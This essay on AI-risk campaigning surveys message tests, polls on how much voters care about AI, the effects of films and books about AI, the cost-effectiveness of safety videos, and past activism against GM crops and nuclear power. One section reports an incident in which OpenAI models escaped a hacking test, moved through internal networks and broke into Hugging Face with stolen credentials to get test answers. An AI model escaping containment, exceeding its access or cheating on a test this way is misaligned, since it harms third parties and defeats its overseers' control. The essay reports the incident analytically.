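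Chance is unlikely to explain this ranking, because each message appeared about 3,500 times. The wording could explain some of it. One unpopular message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in a similar way.

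A bigger limitation is that the test measured which messages people preferred, not what they did in response. It can't show whether the winning message would move half the population or one person in a hundred. The average may also mislead a group that needs a few committed volunteers. Suppose a message about extinction makes five people out of 100 want to join and doesn't interest the other 95, while a message about jobs makes all 100 mildly sympathetic. The jobs message would win this test, but PauseAI would probably gain more from the extinction message.

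Jobs were the winning theme, but although people in the foundation's own focus groups cared deeply about them, they rarely saw the danger to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### From agreeing to signing

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) came closer to observing action. In October and early November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned people to read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. All three statements concerned the economy, so the experiment tested a message similar to Seismic's on jobs but did not test a warning of extinction.

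Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that figure by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

The researchers then offered three petitions on Change.org, one matching each statement. The optimistic and balanced texts reduced people's willingness to sign by 3 to 3.5 points. This supports the claim in the paper's subtitle that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". The pessimistic text, which a campaigner would be more likely to use, had no clear effect on willingness to sign, though it seems to have changed opinions.

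About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so when given a link at the end of the survey. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the texts people had read, so the effect of the texts on signing remains unknown. They point out that 3% of the American population would still mean 6.8 million signatures. However, few campaigns can take people through a long questionnaire before asking them to sign.

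That questionnaire may also have hidden some of the pessimistic text's effect, because its questions about robots, AI and job losses had already got everyone thinking about the subject, including the comparison group, who read no statement. But even the effect on opinion didn't last. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 participants again a couple of months later, they found no difference in policy preferences between people who had read different texts.

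### What the Hugging Face incident changed

In July 2026, campaigners gained the kind of precedent that extinction warnings had lacked. OpenAI (2026) revealed on 21 July that some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype, had escaped from a test and attacked another company. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards to find out how much they could do in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises.

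The test environment had no direct internet access. The models could only install software packages through an intermediary server, so they found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server's software. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the exercises. They used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to break into its systems to get test solutions from its database.

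Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate consequences were limited, but observers called the incident the first real case of an AI developer losing control in the way researchers had long feared.

The incident supports part of the extinction argument. Capable systems pursued a goal by means their developer had not intended, and a supposedly isolated environment failed to contain them. But OpenAI had told the models to hack, and it believes they were "hyperfocused" on passing the test. Nothing in its account suggests that they were seeking power or trying to harm anyone.

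Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how Americans reacted to messages about AI in two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious held the rounds in late July and in August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The July script said catastrophe was worth worrying about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

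For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the Hugging Face story. Most participants had never heard of it and many were horrified, and Engagious says they stopped seeing catastrophic risk as implausible scaremongering. It recommends this order:

1. Present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the models' escape and the attack on Hugging Face.
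3. Future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI itself threatening humanity.
4. Government action, such as federal testing, incident reports and a way to switch systems off in a crisis.

Engagious had planned to start with present concerns and build towards catastrophe. It had not expected to need a real incident in between.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, so readers can't judge how large its "sizable persuasive effect" was. People in focus groups hear one another's reactions, and small groups don't represent the country. The August script also differed in other ways, such as including an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and leaving out an earlier claim that AI makes people dumber. Engagious doesn't report testing the message in another order, so starting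 with jobs may have made no difference.

The finding fits the British evidence in *UK Compass*, a survey that Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights ran with YouGov in December 2025, with an effective sample of 2,774 adults. Respondents feared AI's role in biological weapons and nuclear control, but those dangers felt more distant to them than losing their privacy or seeing AI replace low-paid workers. If implausibility is the problem, a real incident should help more than a change of subject. Seismic ran its test nine months before the Hugging Face attack, and the extinction message might do better if the test were repeated now.

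The British researchers also tested five policy messages, on issues such as copyright and worker protections. The best ones named who was responsible, described a tangible consequence and proposed a clear remedy. Hopeful messages without these features did well at first but lost their appeal when people thought them over. A warning about extinction could have all three features if it named the companies building superintelligence, used the July incident to show what losing control looks like, and asked for a treaty.

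People in the July groups supported the six policies that Engagious tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That helps the case for leading with present harms, since campaigners who want only those policies don't need to convince anyone that AI could kill everyone. But none of the six policies is a pause. Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement, which is much closer to what PauseAI wants.

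### Concern without priority

Concern about AI can be widespread without deciding how people vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 91% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that guardrails on AI were important, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But when AP-NORC asked which issues were among the most important to their vote, only 35% named AI, compared with 85% who named the economy.

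Politicians' staff seem to think it matters even less. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional aides in the spring on which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections.

| Source | Measure | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October 2026 | Among the most important issues in respondents' vote | 35% | Cost of living 84%, health care 69%, Iran war 64% |
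| Gallup, 1–19 October 2026 | "Extremely important" to respondents' vote for Congress | 30% (data-centre construction) | Situation in Iran 47% |
| Punchbowl News, spring 2026 | Congressional aides' guesses at voters' top three issues | 6% (AI and data centres) | Inflation and cost of living 93%, health care 37% |

The 35% figure is generous because people could name several issues. The five that EconoTimes lists add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three. The figure also covers every reason for caring about AI, from electricity bills to extinction. The aides' 6% is lower partly because they could choose only three issues, and AI may have become a bigger issue since the spring. Even so, aides who expect almost nobody to base their vote on AI have little reason to tell their bosses to fight the industry over it.

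Other polls before the election found the same order of priorities. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, health care and the Iran war topped Gallup's list. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reported that about eight in ten registered voters wanted Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities.

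These rankings are the best argument for talking about jobs, because a campaign can attach AI to something voters already rank highly. A growing minority of workers also fear for their own jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. But if AI becomes part of the argument about the economy, politicians can answer it with economic policy.

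### Broad and narrow coalitions

A broad alliance of workers, parents and people who oppose data centres could attract more people than a movement about extinction has. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed building an AI data centre in their community, and local ballots in November also went heavily against data centres. Members of the alliance needn't support the same party. A July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of American adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In Britain, reining in billionaires' power over technology was the only theme in *UK Compass* that appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK.

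However, nominal allies don't always turn up in person, as the tiny crowd outside OpenAI during the October walkout showed. The rush to join PauseAI UK after Coxon's resignation suggests that a warning about extinction from someone people believe can also recruit them, at least online.

The bigger difficulty is that politicians can satisfy parents with age limits on chatbots, workers with money for retraining, and local residents by moving a data centre to another county. Each partner could then leave the campaign with a real victory while companies continued to build superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns on everyday harms could "stall at shallow interventions" of this kind, or provoke the industry into a counter-campaign.

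They hope that campaigners can steer public anger towards rules that could also help against catastrophic risks. Outrage over a teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot, for example, might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a lasting environmental agenda, though they say they are not predicting the same outcome.

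The Hugging Face incident casts some doubt on this hope. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so a law about products for children would not have covered it. A duty to test models before release would not have prevented the attack either, because the models escaped during a test. Rules on how companies contain their models would have been more relevant. Campaigners who worry about extinction should ask whether a proposed law covers what happens inside a company before it has a product to sell.

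By that standard, opponents of data centres may be the most useful allies. Training advanced AI takes enormous computing power, and blocking a data centre removes the power it would have supplied, whatever its opponents' reasons. But the developer may just build elsewhere, and residents who have kept a data centre out of their own area have little reason to care where it goes.

A narrow coalition can hold out for a treaty, but politicians can ignore it if it stays small. It is probably better to work with a broad alliance on shared demands while keeping a separate organisation that campaigns for a pause. The alliance would help make AI an election issue, and the separate group would keep campaigning after the other partners had settled. The separate group would have to be strong enough to survive the problem Leicht described, in which people with more popular causes take over.

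### Leading with a reason one thinks secondary

Leading with jobs and children also raises a question of honesty. Trippenbach and colleagues write of the AI safety community, "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", but they recommend telling the public about other issues first. A parent who joins to protect children from chatbots might feel used on learning that the organisers see that cause mainly as a means to a different goal.

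Some of this is ordinary politics, since someone who fears extinction can also sincerely want to protect children. Trippenbach and colleagues have also published their strategy.

Hiding a reason for a campaign is harder to defend when that reason leads to a different demand. A parent might support age limits for chatbots but oppose an international halt to more capable AI, perhaps because they hope it will cure a sick child. If organisers know this and keep quiet about the halt, they are counting the parent's support towards something the parent would reject. They also risk opponents reading the strategy and showing it to parents.

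The script that Engagious recommends mostly avoids this problem, because the audience hears about both jobs and catastrophe and can accept one without the other. But campaigners who use it need to be careful with the middle part, which says the models engaged in deception. OpenAI's account describes a break-in to cheat on a test and doesn't say that the models lied to anyone.

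## What books, films and online video do to opinion

A book or film can hold people's attention for hours, whereas message tests show them only a few sentences. Studies of *The Day After* and *An Inconvenient Truth* found smaller or briefer effects than the films' reputation suggests. Trippenbach and colleagues list both among films that made an issue more important to the public and mobilised people.

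The effects of books, films and online video on opinion are hard to measure because people choose what they read and watch. According to a Big Think column, *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *The Passion of the Christ* mostly attracted people who already agreed with them, and these viewers left with stronger beliefs. Even a film that changes its viewers' opinions may barely affect national opinion if few people see it.

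### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri during and after a nuclear attack. *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, more than half of American adults. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win them support. With an audience that size, any large change in viewers' opinions should have shown up in national polls.

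Views on policy hardly moved after *The Day After* aired. For *Before and After The Day After* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, both before and after it. They found that the film had not transformed views of armaments or nuclear war. To their surprise, it seemed to help President Reagan, whose nuclear policies the freeze campaigners opposed. Support for a freeze also stayed level, but polls in 1982 had put it as high as eight in ten, so it had little room to rise. David Craig, who wrote a book about the film, told GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) that it caused only "a nominal shift in public opinion".

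*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. After the broadcast, respondents rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower and felt less able to help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

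Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak think the publicity affected them. If so, a film can influence far more people than those who watch it. But there was no comparison group that hadn't been exposed to the publicity, so other news could explain some of the change, such as the Soviet walkout from missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. The public also feared nuclear war before the film. Powell, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, notes that expectations of a nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling.

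According to the subtitle of Craig's book, which ABC 17 News describes, *The Day After* "Helped End the Cold War", partly through its effect on Reagan. Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* reports that Reagan saw the film before it was broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective and left me greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war.

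That was already Reagan's policy. Two days after the broadcast he told the public that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know". Overpeck found no immediate effect on his foreign policy, and Reagan kept insisting that the United States place new missiles in Europe. He signed a treaty abolishing such missiles in 1987, but by then the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The film clearly moved Reagan, but there is much less evidence that it changed what he did. A head of government who watches a frightening film about AI might likewise decide to build AI faster than China.

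### Two climate films

About 10% of Americans saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which global warming abruptly causes an ice age. The main American study, Leiserowitz's *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), used two nationally representative surveys, one a week before the release and one four weeks after it. The second included extra people who had seen the film. In a later account of the study, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz reports that 83% of those who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't.

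Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences between the two groups, but people already worried about the climate may still have been more likely to see the film. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap, its direct effect on national opinion would be only about 1.1 points, because nine in ten Americans didn't see it. A separate poll that June (WorldPublicOpinion 2004) found that watching the film did not significantly affect attitudes.

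Two European studies avoided the selection problem by questioning the same people as they entered and left the cinema. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, collected 301 complete questionnaires in Norwich. Only 5% of respondents had come because they were interested in climate or environmental films, while 74% had liked the trailer. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. However, respondents' average rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their own lifetimes fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale.

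*Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) found much the same among 1,118 filmgoers in six German cities. After seeing the film, they thought climate change less likely but were more willing to act or to demand political action.

The good intentions people have after seeing a film may not last. Lowe and colleagues invited viewers back for focus groups a month later, and 11 came. One had started recycling more, but another said that "the feelings fade" as daily life takes over. Public curiosity was also brief. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart found that traffic to websites about global warming was higher than usual from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after. Some organisations launched their websites on release day and missed the first part of the rise.

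*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) measured what people did after the release of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary. It used a nonprofit's records of 12,902 carbon offsets, which are payments to projects that reduce emissions, and a list of the 1,389 American postal areas where cinemas had shown the film. In the two months after the release, purchases of offsets from the nonprofit, Carbonfund, rose by 50% within ten miles of those areas relative to purchases farther away.

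People near those cinemas usually bought more offsets, but Jacobsen allowed for this by comparing how each group's purchases changed. His result covers everyone in an area, so it doesn't depend on comparing viewers with people who didn't see the film. Something else that summer could have affected the areas near cinemas more, but the timing fits the film well.

The effect was tiny in absolute terms. Carbonfund sold an average of about 516 offsets a month over the 25 months of data, so a 50% rise for two months would mean roughly 500 extra sales at most. Those sales would be worth about $50,000, while the film took around $20 million at the box office in those months. Gore's audience may also have driven less or used less electricity, but Jacobsen could not measure this.

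By the third month the difference between the areas had returned to normal. An offset usually covered a year, so buyers had no reason to buy another so soon, and this alone doesn't show that people lost interest. The following summer is a better test, and Jacobsen found little evidence that the same people bought again.

### Books and films about AI

In September 2025, MIRI took its case for public candour to general readers with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). It reached seventh on the New York Times bestseller list for combined print and electronic nonfiction and eighth on the list for hardcover nonfiction, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The New Yorker and the Guardian named it among the year's best books.

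A bestseller rank compares a book's sales with those of other books but doesn't show how many copies it sold. Even 100,000 American buyers would be only about 0.03% of the population. A book like this can affect national opinion only through interviews and reviews, or by persuading influential readers.

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and people may lose control. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it gained short-term media attention, but they doubt that this led to public action. They did not test the scenario on readers.

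*The AI Doc*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and later moved to the streaming service Peacock. Roher, who is expecting his first child, interviews people who fear extinction and then people who expect AI to bring enormous benefits. On its web page for the film, the Center for Humane Technology offers viewers a discussion guide and invites them to join a campaign called the Human Movement. The number who join would be a better measure of the film's effect than ticket sales.

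Emily Bender, who appears in the film, thinks it misinforms its audience. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) call it hype "of the doomer-booster variety" and prefer *Ghost in the Machine*, a more historical documentary that premiered at the same festival. A third film, Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, was showing at the Tribeca festival by June. In a review for TheWrap, Weitzman (2026) called it both enlightening and "anxiety-provoking". A good review is weak evidence that a film changes opinions, and people who choose to watch an ominous documentary about AI are probably already worried.

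Short films can reach more people because they are free to watch online. The best known is *Slaughterbots*, which the Future of Life Institute released in 2017. It shows swarms of tiny drones assassinating people, so it is about the misuse of autonomous weapons rather than AI escaping human control. The filmmaker Michaël Trazzi estimates that the institute's three most popular YouTube videos, about slaughterbots and nuclear war, have around 12 million views in total. That figure may count the same person more than once, and it doesn't measure whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

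A topical feature film might reach a wider public, but cinema audiences are hard to predict. Fuster (2026) reports in *Logged Out* that *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's 2026 drama about Facebook, took $5.5 million on its opening weekend. *The Social Network*, the 2010 film it follows, opened to $22 million.

### An evening at Harvard

The most direct measurement of how the MIRI book's argument affects opinion comes from a public talk Soares gave at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of anonymous surveys that the audience answered at the beginning and end.

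Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose by one range, from a midpoint of 50% to one of 70%. That overstates the change, since 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

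People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Previous familiarity | Respondents | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts is based on only two people. The pattern among the others is more convincing, and it fits ControlAI's view that many people have never heard the argument. But only 16 of the 89 people in the analysis knew little or nothing about the subject beforehand, including one who had heard nothing about it.

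The audience was unusual in other ways. The organisers advertised the talk mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to the Harvard Book Store's mailing list, and people chose to come and hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though that survey did not tell respondents to assume unimpeded development.

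About 180 people attended, and the analysis covers the 89 whose answers Kestin and Soares could match across surveys. Another 40 completed only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk hadn't impressed them, the results exaggerate its effect. Even though their answers were anonymous, respondents may also have wanted to please a speaker they had just listened to for an hour. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so the change may have faded as quickly as the Norwich filmgoers' feelings did.

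The study shows that some people who choose to hear the full argument find it more convincing afterwards, even when someone challenges it. It can't show how a random sample of voters would respond, and a talk to 180 people has no measurable effect on national opinion.

### The price of a minute's attention

Online video reaches far more people for the money. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to compare channels in the way that GiveWell compares charities, by what they achieve per dollar. Their formula is:

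**Adjusted minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost**

The first three terms give the total minutes people spent watching. The audience score is 1 for a random person and higher for people with more influence or ability to help. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early and well-known AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how closely the message matches what the donor wants to say. A donor who would rather recruit researchers than call for a pause might give a pause video 0.5.

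Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Miles's channel for 31.6 million minutes, assuming they saw a third of each video. Miles had received about $300,000 in grants over three years, so Abramovitch put the cost of ten years' work at $1 million. That gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. Miles's fidelity score is 1 by definition. With an alignment score of 1 and Abramovitch's audience score of 12, the result is about 379 adjusted minutes per dollar.

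The cost and the share watched are both rough guesses, but either would have to be wrong by a factor of 12 to matter as much as the audience score. Abramovitch and Chen say that score normally ranges from 0.1 to 100.

| Audience score | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| 1 (average person) | 32 |
| 4 (score for Rational Animations, another channel) | 126 |
| 12 (score for Miles) | 379 |
| 100 (top of the normal range) | 3,160 |

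Abramovitch gave Miles a score of 12 after asking about 50 people to name creators of AI safety videos. They all named Miles first, and three people said they worked in the field because of him. This is some evidence that Miles recruits researchers, but little evidence that he persuades voters. A campaign to change public opinion should use a score much closer to 1.

Adjusting the minutes of attention changes how Miles's videos compare with ordinary advertising. Abramovitch and Chen calculate that a Super Bowl advertisement buys about 8 minutes of attention per dollar before production costs. They triple this to 24 because the viewers are mostly American. Miles's videos are about 16 times as cost-effective as the advertisement on the adjusted figures, but only about four times as cost-effective on unadjusted minutes.

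Disputes over basic data, such as viewing time and cost, can change a channel's ranking. The published ranking gave Trazzi's TikTok videos a score of 18. He replied that it had undercounted the videos' viewing time about tenfold and overstated his costs, and that the correct score was 389. Abramovitch was willing to correct the data but insisted on counting Trazzi's unpaid work, which put the cost at $26,000 instead of $8,000. If Trazzi is right about viewing time and Abramovitch about cost, the score is about 120.

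Donors may already be using estimates of viewing time per dollar. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship* cites an estimate of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as a reason to train twenty new video makers full-time for three months. But Abramovitch and Chen measured the average performance of existing channels, not how much more viewing extra funding would produce, and beginners may do worse.

A reply, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. That seems right. A campaign could instead give each video its own link, count how many viewers write to a politician or volunteer, and work out the cost of each letter or volunteer. This would miss people who acted months later, but it would measure something campaigners want.

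### Stories that look like fantasy

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* give audiences familiar reference points for a machine takeover. But they worry that such films also make the danger seem to belong with superhero villains rather than in serious policy discussion.

The Norwich filmgoers' responses support both views. One said *The Day After Tomorrow* made climate change "more real than just going down a page of statistics". Another said the film was so unreal that people would see the danger as "a million miles away", "just like fantasy". Questionnaires in Norwich and Germany suggest that both reactions were common, since viewers became more concerned or more willing to act but also came to think climate change less likely.

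In the American survey, by contrast, people who had seen the film were more likely than others to believe that global warming could cause a new ice age. The European results are more reliable on this point because they compare the same people before and after seeing the film. But the surveys asked different questions, and a film can convince people that a strange outcome is possible while making them doubt that anything like it will happen in their lifetimes.

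Some of the doubt came from not knowing which parts were true. One Norwich viewer complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and thought the film would have had more impact if this had been clear. Another would have taken the same story more seriously from the BBC. Filmmakers who want to warn people about AI could clearly separate fact from fiction, for instance by showing how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and then imagining what more capable models might do.

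Familiar fiction is probably most useful for explaining the danger to people who already take it seriously. The peer who recommended *Ex Machina* to the House of Lords used it to explain why people couldn't simply switch off a dangerous machine. Fiction is a poor way to convince sceptics that such a machine will be built. *AI 2027* tries to convince them as well as explain the danger, by giving its story a timetable, but if 2027 ends without the events it describes, some readers will dismiss the danger as well as the timetable.

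## Has activism restrained a technology before?

Changing public opinion won't help campaigners much if nobody can hold back a powerful technology. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues roughly that nobody can. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he writes that "proliferation is the default" for general-purpose technologies, which spread through a whole economy as electricity did. The Ottoman Empire resisted the printing press until 1727, and Japan's rulers kept out most foreign trade for more than two centuries, but both gave way.

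In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) argues that governments can delay a technology even if it spreads in the long run, and that a short delay to AI might matter a great deal. Harrison also thinks general-purpose technologies are the wrong comparison, because scattered inventors developed most of them, whereas a few rich companies are building advanced AI amid a rivalry between the United States and China. The study therefore looks at six areas in which activists opposed something that companies or governments badly wanted. It counts marches, open letters and other public advocacy as protest.

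| Outcome | Estimated contribution of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of Harvard's SCoPEx geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of Britain's SPICE geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
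| First national bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties that followed Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden's abandonment of its bomb programme, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, 1990 | 1–10 |

An estimate of 40 percentage points means that protest raised the chance of the outcome by that much, for example from 40% to 80%. Harrison originally subtracted the chance without protest from 100%. A reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that this treated the outcome as certain once people had protested. If a ban had a 60% chance without protest and a 70% chance with it, the original method would credit protest with 40 points instead of 10. Harrison changed the definition in response.

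The figures are still educated guesses. Harrison, who discloses having taken part in AI protests, spent two to five hours on each case except genetically modified crops, which were the subject of a separate, much longer study. Parts of the post are rushed. For example, it says that Italy never introduced nuclear power, but the country had several nuclear power stations and closed them after a 1987 referendum.

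Harrison also chose cases where activists got at least some of what they wanted, so the list can't show how often they fail. Hindsight may create the opposite bias, because an abandoned technology can look as if it would never have worked, and people forget that anyone had to stop it.

### Modified crops in Europe

In the early 1990s the European Union and most of its governments favoured genetically modified crops, which they expected to make farming more competitive. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, traces how this changed. In 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government announced that ten people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. This destroyed trust in the officials who were vouching for modified food, even though BSE had nothing to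 do with genetic modification.

Unlabelled American soya containing some genetically modified beans reached Europe later that year. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. This was also unrelated to modified food, but it made genetic technology seem more alarming. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of people in Britain who strongly opposed modified food rose from 29% to 40%.

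Activists against genetically modified crops put much of their effort into pressuring the companies that bought them. Their protests were often small and theatrical. At one in the Netherlands, people dressed as a genetically engineered strawberry, the Grim Reaper and the Devil. Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes of soya unless the supplier could guarantee that none of it was modified. The British frozen food chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, dropped modified soya from a range of products, and Sainsbury's and other supermarkets followed. Monsanto, the main American seed company, spent $1.6 million on advertising in Britain and France in 1998. Unfavourable opinions in Britain rose from 44% to 51% during the campaign, though they may have been rising anyway.

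Schurman (2004) argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that the structure of the industry was a primary reason the movement against genetically modified food succeeded. Supermarkets could drop modified ingredients at little cost because shoppers got no obvious benefit from them, but seed companies could reach those shoppers only through the supermarkets.

The approval process also made obstruction easy. Wüger (2006), in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, explains that any member state could object to a product another state wanted to approve. The governments then needed a large majority to reach a decision, the whole procedure had no deadline, and a national authority still had to give its written consent at the end. Dominique Voynet, a Green who became France's environment minister in 1997, refused that consent for two products.

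In October 1998 the EU approved its last genetically modified product for several years. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would try to block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing these products. The EU never formally adopted a moratorium and denied having one, but a World Trade Organization panel found that a general de facto moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006).

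The desire to protect European farmers from American competition does not explain Europe's moratorium on new genetically modified crops very well. Europe grew at most 12% of the soya it used, so shutting out American beans mainly threatened to make animal feed more expensive, and the rules also hurt European biotechnology companies. Sabotage does not explain it either. In the best-known British raid, Greenpeace activists cut down a field of modified maize in July 1999, a month after five governments had announced the moratorium.

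Approvals resumed after 2003, but by Harrison's count Europe still planted only one genetically modified crop twenty years later and grew 0.05% of the world total. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* (2007) called the campaign's success a rare achievement that depended on "peculiar circumstances", and predicted that this success would become harder to sustain.

The EU first substantially loosened its restrictions on genetically modified plants on 17 June 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), gene-edited plants are now exempt from the old rules if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides don't qualify, and governments may still ban the cultivation of any plant under the old rules. Activists thus held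 back a profitable technology for 27 years without vast crowds, and many of the restrictions remain.

### Nuclear power

Activists against nuclear power used similar tactics in many countries but got very different results. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt tried to explain why in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which compared Sweden, France, the United States and West Germany. According to Honda's summary in *Political Process Approach* (1997), Kitschelt's theory is that results depend on how open a political system is to newcomers and how well the state can carry out its decisions.

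| Country | Open to newcomers? | Able to carry out decisions? | Expected tactics | Expected policy gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Working within the system | Large |
| United States | Yes | No | Working within the system | Small |
| France | No | Yes | Confrontation | Small |
| West Germany | No | No | Confrontation | Small |

France fits well, since it built one of the world's largest reactor fleets despite big protests. Sweden fits less well. After a referendum in 1980, its parliament resolved to close every reactor by 2010. Activists had won this promise, but later governments were able to break it. Sweden went on to finish all twelve reactors in its programme, closed only two by the deadline, and then allowed companies to replace the rest.

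Honda also objects that the theory can't explain why a movement changes over time, because political institutions hardly change. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb complains that almost all such research covers the same few countries. Kolb compared 18 countries and found that public opinion and divisions among politicians mattered as well as institutions. The difficulty of the goal also mattered. In Denmark, Ireland and Norway, activists began while nuclear power was only a plan, which governments could drop without writing off any reactors. Austria had already built its first reactor when voters narrowly refused to let it open in 1978. Another comparative study, *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, argues that neither a hostile public nor sizeable protests were enough to change policy.

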